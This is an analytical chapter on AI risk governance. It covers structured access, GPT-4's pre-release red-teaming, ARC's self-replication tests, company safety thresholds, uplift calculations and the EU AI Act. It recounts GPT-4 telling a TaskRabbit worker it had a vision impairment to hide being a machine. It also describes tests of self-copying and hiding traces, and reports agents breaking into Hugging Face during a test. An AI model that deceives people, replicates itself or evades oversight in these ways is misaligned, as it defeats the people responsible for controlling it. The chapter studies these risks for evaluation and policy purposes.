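Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. If users have the weights, they can retrain the model to do what its developer had prevented.

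Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them. He thought withholding information could seldom separate good uses from bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would be offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This blocked good and bad uses alike, and only until a user found substitute code online.

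A developer that keeps a model on a server can control its use more precisely. For example, a customer might want to offer a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The customer's software can put a few examples before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics, and GPT-3 will probably follow the pattern. OpenAI can read what the software sends and notice if the customer broadens the product without saying so.

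Shevlane responded to the objection that controlled access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He argued that open release does not distribute the kind of power that matters, because each user can do as they like with the model but gains no say over what others do with it. He also argued that wide availability does not necessarily benefit the weak most, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. He wanted governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access, and suggested a shared platform where experts would decide them for many developers' models.

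Shevlane's reply is a good argument against treating openness as democracy, but he concedes that the developer holds the power until somebody else sets the rules. When he was writing, OpenAI did not want its customers to build open-ended chatbots with GPT-3. In November 2022, it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, since it had learned a lot about training assistants in the meantime, but it did not need anyone's permission.

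Structured access also works only while comparable weights are hard to get. If another developer publishes a similarly capable model, anyone the first company turns away can download that one instead. By 2024 OpenAI had set capability thresholds for its own releases, but it expected the most advanced abilities of the time to spread widely eventually. It urged governments to strengthen defences such as the screening of DNA orders, and on this view controlling access gives them time to do so.

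### A catalogue of harms from text

While OpenAI was deciding who could use GPT-3, researchers at DeepMind described 21 risks of such models, in six areas, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021).

| Area | Risks | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text |
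| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals or infers private or sensitive information |
| Misinformation | 3 | The model produces false or misleading statements |
| Malicious uses | 4 | A person uses the model to cause harm |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | A user trusts or misjudges a system that converses like a person |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Widely used applications bring uneven benefits, job losses or environmental costs |

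They marked each risk as observed or anticipated, and listed stereotyping as observed. In one experiment they cited, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" in 23 percent of cases. Some stereotypes are harder to see. If a model that writes fantasy stories never makes a woman the villain, a reviewer has to compare many stories to notice the bias. A remedy for one risk can also worsen another, because measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups.

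The list covers far more than the malicious uses that had worried OpenAI in 2019, and many of its harms require no bad intent. But every harm on it comes about through a person who reads the text or uses the model, or through the effects of a whole industry. The closest the list comes to autonomous action is advice that might nudge a user toward something illegal, which the user would still have to do. In the entry on cyberattacks, the model helps write the code and a person carries out the attack.

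This was partly deliberate. Weidinger and colleagues excluded superintelligence and anything that seemed to need abilities several years away, and referred readers to other work, including a DeepMind paper on aligning language agents by their co-author Kenton. They also left out risks that depend on a particular application. That was a sensible way to keep a long document manageable, but language-model agents are one such application, and the first ones appeared about two years after the team finished writing.

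*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many earlier lists of AI risks, used a later version of the taxonomy as its starting framework. The compilers chose that version partly because it and related papers were among the most cited they had found.

### Restricted release in 2026

Help with cyberattacks was one of 21 entries in the 2021 list. In April 2026, this risk led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was much better at hacking than earlier ones, to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. In 2024, OpenAI had suggested giving providers of critical infrastructure early access to advanced models to improve their defences, and had compared such a limited release to responsible disclosure. The comparison fits this case better than it fitted GPT-2, because software usually has a maker who can repair its flaws.

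## Testing GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities (2023)

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tried to find out what harm it could do. Some of them ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it.

### What the experts tried

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI recruited specialists in fields from education and law to biological and nuclear risks. They worked as red teams, looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. They had access to early versions of GPT-4, including one that followed instructions but had few safeguards. That version is the right one for testing dangerous abilities, because testers can't see what a model could do if it refuses, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal.

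To test whether GPT-4 could help people make weapons, experts put the same questions to it and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. It was most useful to people with no scientific training. But many of its answers, especially the longer ones, were vague, impractical or wrong, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that anyone building such a weapon would also need hard-to-get materials and laboratory equipment.

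The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short programs and, given some background on the target, draft realistic phishing emails. It was poor at writing code to exploit the flaws.

One tester connected GPT-4 to several tools, including a search of the chemical literature, a chemical synthesis planner and a program that checked whether a supplier sold a given compound. Starting from a leukemia drug, the system found similar chemicals that were for sale. The drug was a harmless choice, but the same steps could find substitutes for a dangerous compound. GPT-4 could not have done this from a chat window without the tools.

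OpenAI admitted that its choice of experts had shaped the findings. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. OpenAI wanted this test because it expected seeking power to be useful for most goals, which is close to Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence.

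ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that ran the code it wrote and let it reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. They tested parts of this separately, with tasks that included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

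The TaskRabbit test became famous, and ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later explained how it worked. The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Its task was to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them. The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so one of them carried out the model's browser commands by hand and gave it the contents of each page as text.

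GPT-4 offered $20, and a worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted this proposal and wrote in a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the site presented one more puzzle. The worker then asked, with a laugh, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

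The CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's answer, and the researcher stopped the test there, so the model never got into the account. OpenAI's version ends earlier, with the worker providing the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, also notes how much human help it involved. Still, nothing in the published prompt told GPT-4 to deny being a machine. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that the model could invent a convincing lie when that helped with its task, but poor evidence that it could carry out a plan by itself.

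ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own, but it had tested early versions and could not fine-tune them for the tasks. Shorter text limits and weaker problem-solving had limited those versions, and the version OpenAI released was better in both respects. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version to reach a reliable judgement, but released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

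ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organization METR, repeated the exercise more carefully. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on twelve tasks for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, make copies of themselves and adapt to new difficulties. This time they did not help agents that got stuck. According to the team's summary, *ARC Evals new report*, they judged it highly unlikely that casual users could get the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude close to this ability without fine-tuning. But they also thought that better scaffolding would make the agents more capable, and that a developer could accidentally make them more capable by fine-tuning for other purposes.

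ARC asked the question Bostrom had raised about agents with goals of their own, but within a procedure designed for assistants. OpenAI was preparing a product for the public, and its main safeguards were refusals and monitoring for abuse. Those safeguards make sense when a person asks for help with a weapon, but they offer little protection against an agent that escapes during testing, before it has any users.

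Developers soon began running such tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the company's next major model succeeded in none of 100 trials of autonomous replication, although it completed some of the steps. The success rate doesn't show how far the model got, because a trial counts as a failure whichever step the model fails at.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

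Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned such tests into a general scheme. Toby Shevlane had moved from Oxford to Google DeepMind, and his co-authors included Dafoe and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. The paper defined extreme risks as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society.

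They separated a model's capabilities from its propensity. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, for example by checking whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but reliably refuse to, or it may tend to cause harm but lack the ability to succeed.

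"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building AI systems, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Most of these would be as useful to a human criminal as to a misaligned system. Situational awareness is an exception because it includes being able to tell a test from real use, which would mainly help a system that behaves well only when someone is checking.

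Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it was misaligned. The developer therefore assesses capability first, and needs less assurance about the model's behaviour if it could not do serious damage even in the worst case. If it could, the developer needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that the model behaves well.

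That evidence is hard to get, because a model that declines to break into a test server a thousand times may still do so in the next situation. Showing that it can break in takes only one success. Shevlane and colleagues therefore expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations.

Both kinds of test are meant to affect training as well as release. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models and tries to predict how the large one will turn out. It then tests the large model at intervals during training. If the half-trained model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, the developer could pause to find out why, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. The case for stopping is stronger if an alignment test also shows the model trying to deceive its overseers, because it might then use its abilities without anyone asking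 it to.

At release, the same results help determine who gets access and with what safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues recommended starting with a few users, adding more as evidence of safety accumulates, and testing again whenever the developer gives the model new tools. They also thought a company might need to test a model before its own engineers used it. METR addressed this concern in 2026 when it assessed agents inside AI companies. It also still tests models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

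Shevlane and colleagues discussed the scheme's weaknesses at length. Testers can miss an ability that a model already has. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. A developer can also spoil a test by training a model to pass it, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. To guard against this, outside auditors could keep some of their tests secret.

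### Uplift

The experts who compared GPT-4 with search engines were measuring uplift, the improvement in what people can achieve with a model over what they can achieve without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which people with no expertise in biology tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet.

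Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect depends on how many people would succeed anyway. Suppose 10 in 100 people succeed with only the internet. Their odds are 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, which is a probability of 0.52/1.52, or about 34 percent. The uplift is 24 percentage points, or 24 more feasible protocols for every 100 people who try.

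Suppose that on an easier task, 88 people in 100 succeed with the model and 85 without it. The raw score is much higher than 34, but the uplift is only three points. A company that went by raw scores would put its strongest safeguards on the easier task. Even if those safeguards blocked all of the model's help, 85 people in 100 would still succeed.

Writing a protocol is also just one step toward a weapon. Suppose that 1 percent of people with a feasible protocol could carry it out in a laboratory, whether or not they had the model. Of 10,000 people who tried, 10 would then succeed without the model and 34 with it. The uplift would shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point, but the number of successes would more than triple, which may be unacceptable if each one could start an epidemic.

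CSIS reports that a trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a series of laboratory tasks. This is reassuring, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

Uplift also depends on what else people could use. Comparing each model only with the previous release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can hide a gradual increase in risk. OpenAI's current policy avoids this for biological and chemical threats by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

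When an agent works alone, there is no human attacker to compare it with, so its raw score matters more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests autonomy and uplift separately in cybersecurity. For autonomy, agents attempt attacks in 32 simulated environments. For uplift, the report uses capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. But agents solve these puzzles too, and nobody attempts them without a model, so the results measure skill that might help an attacker rather than uplift itself.

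### From tests to company policies

When ARC tested GPT-4, OpenAI had not published what test results would stop the release. Companies began to fill this gap with frontier safety policies, in which they commit to adding safeguards when their models reach stated capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 there were twelve such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

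Under a typical policy, the company describes an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle in the usual way, then tests its models for it, ideally in a way that reveals their full capabilities. If a model has the ability, the company protects the weights more strongly against theft and limits how people can use the model. METR found that nine of the twelve policies gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development.

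The three leading developers set fairly similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but different ones for autonomy. The table compares the versions in force at the end of 2025.

| Policy | Threshold for biological and chemical misuse | Treatment of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. A higher threshold covers help to state programmes. | Autonomous AI research and development |
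| OpenAI, version 2 | High: the model helps novices to make known threats. Critical: it helps experts to make highly dangerous new ones, or can complete the whole process without people. | AI self-improvement. High: the effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable research engineer as an assistant. |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Separate thresholds for machine-learning research and for misalignment |

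The misuse thresholds are about uplift, and they specify who gets the help and, in OpenAI's case, the baseline for comparison. The autonomy thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are mainly about AI research, because a model that speeds up its developer's work could bring more dangerous models sooner. ARC had instead asked whether a model could survive and spread without its developer, which a model might do without being very good at AI research. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind had thresholds specifically for misalignment.

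The required safeguards also depend on the category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, a High rating for self-improvement requires stronger security, while a High rating for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed a model's release only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The second version, published in April 2025, ties safeguards more directly to capability. A model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development.

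The 2025 revision also moved some risks out of the main system. OpenAI would handle persuasion through other policies. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became "research categories", for which the company was still working out how harm might happen and how to test for it. Treating replication as a distant risk was reasonable, given that GPT-4o had scored zero the year before. Long-range autonomy is harder to defend as a research category, because developers were trying to give their agents the ability to work alone on long tasks.

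Anthropic made a larger change in early 2026 with version 3 of its policy, which separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans and adds a safety roadmap and published risk reports. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

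Reactions to version 3 were mixed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still depended largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A threshold is a weaker commitment if the company can rewrite it as a model approaches it.

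In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That phrase describes autonomy, although these policies had first included cybersecurity mainly as a form of misuse. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these protections would also block some legitimate work by people securing their own systems.

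By then, OpenAI had accepted that checks before release were not enough. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had paused some training while it improved isolation and monitoring. Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards during development. The company was also rewriting its framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

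### Do cyber tests predict attacks?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argued that a high score on a hacking test does not show how much harm will follow, because risk also depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much damage they do with it. Attackers may ignore a model that performs well on tests if it doesn't solve their actual problem.

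Their main example was phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in attacks in 2023, even though ChatGPT was available by then and language models write good phishing emails. Another organization's count fell suddenly that March, which it attributed to the closure of a provider of free web domains. Apparently, attackers were limited more by the supply of web domains than by their ability to write emails. Some scammers may not even want better emails, because a clumsy one puts off everyone but the most gullible, who are the people they want to reach.

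This is a good objection to treating every capability as a danger, and the same reasoning makes uplift more informative than a raw score. But crime statistics come too late to inform a release decision, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that criminals might just be slow to adopt the technology. Some tests have also become much more realistic since they wrote. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

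The framework also assumes that a human attacker decides whether the model is worth using, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without a criminal choosing to use them.

### Do a model's answers predict what an agent will do?

More recently, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* to many tests of propensity. They argue that a model's answers on these tests are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will behave. The tests describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do, or which action is right. In one well-known test, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

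They compare such tests to personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if people who score high are more outgoing. Nobody has established a similar link between language models' answers and their actions, and there are several reasons to doubt that one exists.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model working inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must say whether it will. An agent in the same position would see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office chatter and an email about upgrading to a new version, and would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement. It could then do almost anything a person can do with a computer, instead of answering yes or no, and each step would change what it saw next. The scaffolding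 might also lead the model to plan and reason in ways that a single question does not.

Their argument does not apply to capability tests, which they explicitly leave aside. ARC's trial had many faults, but GPT-4 did send a false message to a real person. Shevlane and colleagues had anticipated the problem with propensity tests in 2023. They wrote that a model might say it does not object to being shut down, but that this would not show what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

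A model's questionnaire answers may well be related to its actions, since the same weights produce both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. They also accept that questionnaires can measure narrower things, such as how well a model predicts people's moral judgements. But a developer who wants to use the answers as evidence that an agent is safe should have to show that those answers predict the agent's behaviour.

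Evaluators can instead give agents real tools and watch what they do in realistic settings. This is expensive, and a model that recognizes the test may behave differently. It can also be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread by itself could let it spread. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

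## The European Union's AI Act (2021–2026)

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the capability thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic set for themselves and could rewrite. Before the Act, regulators around the world had mostly relied on ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, then argued over it for more than two and a half years. By the end, they were regulating a kind of AI that the proposal had hardly considered.

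### Sorting systems by purpose

The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal called AI a fast evolving family of technologies. The Commission decided to regulate what people use AI for rather than try to keep up with the technology. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the series EU Legislation in Progress, describes a technology-neutral definition of AI and rules that vary with the level of risk.

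The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing whether people can repay a loan. For these uses, the provider first had to check the training data, keep records, make sure a person could oversee the system, and show that it was accurate and secure. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines. Most other systems carried no new duties.

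A system's place in this scheme depended on its intended purpose, the use its provider described in the instructions and advertising. This suits a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows who will use it, can test whether it marks women down, and can tell employers how to supervise it. The Commission seems to have had this kind of program in mind, rather than Bostrom's goal-pursuing agent or a chat assistant.

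The AI Act, as proposed in April 2021, based most duties on a system's intended purpose, which did not fit GPT-3. OpenAI had been selling access to the model for ten months, and customers could use it to write poems or rank job applicants. Because OpenAI intended neither use in particular, it would have had few duties. A customer who turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the quality of training data the customer had never seen.

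### The rewriting after ChatGPT

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT had almost no influence on the text. The Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, but left the Commission to work out later how they would apply. A provider would be exempt if it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith.

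ChatGPT was already famous by June 2023, when the Parliament voted to regulate "foundation models" regardless of how they were used. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

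That autumn the negotiators were moving toward a compromise with stricter duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected, arguing in a joint paper that the law should regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that built such models and competed with much richer American companies.

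The three governments had a principled argument as well as an interest to protect. The whole proposal was built on regulating uses of AI, and a model on a server harms nobody until someone uses it. Critics replied that a company building an application cannot repair faults inside a model it can't inspect. Agents have strengthened this reply, because a business that rents a model can do little about it if training has given the model a tendency to cheat on hard tasks.

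In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to keep both approaches, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It still sorts AI systems by purpose, but a new chapter covers general-purpose models. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

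### What the compute threshold counts

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that it does if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are the basic sums a computer does on decimal numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that works for many language models:

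C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25. At the chip speed and utilization given in the guidelines, 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

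Developers can easily know a model's training compute in advance because they plan their computing budgets before training. They can therefore notify the Commission before the model exists, and must do so within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. No test of dangerous capabilities can work that early. But the Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

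The compute count includes initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The count should therefore include much of the reinforcement learning that makes a language model a good agent, since the model learns from its own attempts. Developers need not count the compute used to train a separate reward model, or a larger model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain much of a large model's ability and stay well under the threshold.

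The count of training operations also stays the same when the model runs for longer. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × *P* operations. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a reply of 500 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and an agent's job of a million tokens takes 4 × 10^17. The agent uses 2,000 times as much computing, perhaps to check its work and try again after errors, but the model's official figure is still 1.2 × 10^25. The count also excludes tools. One tester connected GPT-4 to a chemical search and synthesis planner, which added no training operations.

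In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10^24 operations for the example above. Scaffolding, the software that turns a chat model into an agent, uses no training compute. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could therefore make it work unsupervised for a day without counting as the provider of a new model by this measure.

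The threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, and the model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model lacks the relevant abilities, but it cannot rebut the presumption by citing safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues had likewise recommended in 2023 that capability be considered before safeguards.

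Under the guidelines, a model trained only to play chess or video games is outside the general-purpose rules, even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it can do nothing else. The agents that first made people worry about reward hacking, such as the one that played CoastRunners, would face rules only if someone gave them a regulated purpose.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify in detail how. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to provide that detail. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

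The Code singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mostly risks of misuse. The Code connects loss of control with misalignment, deception and self-replication. Every signatory of its safety chapter has to assess the risk of loss of control, including companies whose own policies set no threshold for misalignment.

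A signatory first writes a framework that sets out levels of risk and what it will do at each. For every model with systemic risk, it then looks for ways the model could cause harm, runs evaluations and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators usually have to take part.

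Once a model is released, signatories have to monitor how people use it and reassess the risks after a serious incident. They must make a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Much of this resembles the companies' own safety policies because the drafters drew on them, but under the Code somebody outside the company receives the reports. The Code also deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Signatories have to consider how autonomously a model can operate, which tools it can access and how closely people oversee it. Possible safeguards include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents among them.

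### One agent under the Act

Suppose a software company in Dublin builds an office agent on an American developer's model and sells it under its own name. A travel agency in Lyon uses the agent to book hotels, pay for them with the agency's card, and write code that copies the bookings into the agency's accounts.

The American developer is the provider of the model. The Dublin company is the provider of the AI system, and the agency is its deployer, an organization that uses a system under its own authority. (Somebody booking her own holiday would not count as a deployer.)

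| Party | Role | Main duties in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Provider of the model | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary. With systemic risk, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Dublin company | Provider of the system | No harmful manipulation. The agent must disclose that it is an AI to people it deals with |
| Lyon agency | Deployer | No prohibited uses. Support for staff in learning to use AI |

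If the agent telephones a hotel, the receptionist must be told that a machine is calling, unless that is already obvious. This duty does not apply when the agent books through the hotel's website without dealing with a person, because it excludes agents that talk only to other machines, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains.

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and booking, paying and coding are not on the high-risk list. It therefore does not oblige the Dublin company to make its agent ask before spending money, or the agency to check the code before it runs. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection and contracts.

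One instruction could change the classification. If the agency told the agent to rank job applicants, it would be using the agent for a listed purpose. If the Dublin company had not intended that use, the agency could itself become the provider of a high-risk system and have to produce all the paperwork designed for a manufacturer.

The case is harder when an agent starts screening workers without being told to. The agency asks it to organize a walking tour, and the agent decides that it needs a guide, collects ten people's profiles and ranks them. Neither company intended the agent to screen workers. Intended purpose is a reasonable test for a product that works as labelled, but an agent chooses its own intermediate steps. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines to help companies classify their systems (Mayer Brown, 2026), but guidelines cannot remove this difficulty while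 the test depends on what the provider intended.

The AI Office supervises the model, and national authorities supervise the Dublin company and the agency. Under a change made in July 2026, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the system if the American developer had itself sold the agent.

### Do existing duties reach agents?

The Commission says the AI Act covers agents. It acknowledges that the Act has no category for them, but argues that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), from the law firm ECIJA, took this as confirmation that the Act covers agents fully. In April, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had been a little more careful, placing agents "mainly" under the rules for general-purpose systems, as Bertuzzi reported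 in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

The Commission has a good case. Providers must address loss of control, among other risks. Their duty to reduce systemic risk applies however the model reaches its users, so they cannot ignore what happens when somebody adds tools to it. And the largest model developers increasingly sell agents themselves, so in the most important cases one company holds most of the duties.

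But the Act can cover an agent without imposing a duty that would have prevented the harm. In the Lyon example, the detailed duties fall on the American developer, which never sees the agency's instructions and may not know how the Dublin company's scaffolding works. The other two companies decide what the agent can access and whether it must ask before acting, yet the Act requires very little of them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and has sought outside technical help with evaluating their safety and security.

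On balance, the Act does fairly well at regulating the companies that make the models behind agents, but it covers what agents do in a particular field only when that field is on its high-risk list.

### Delays and powers

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards were late, and several countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. The postponed rules include the Act's main rule on human oversight, just as companies are giving agents longer stretches of unsupervised work.

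The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For systems under its supervision, the office can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

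These powers matter because the Commission previously had to rely on voluntary cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff members were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

### Agents that escape before release

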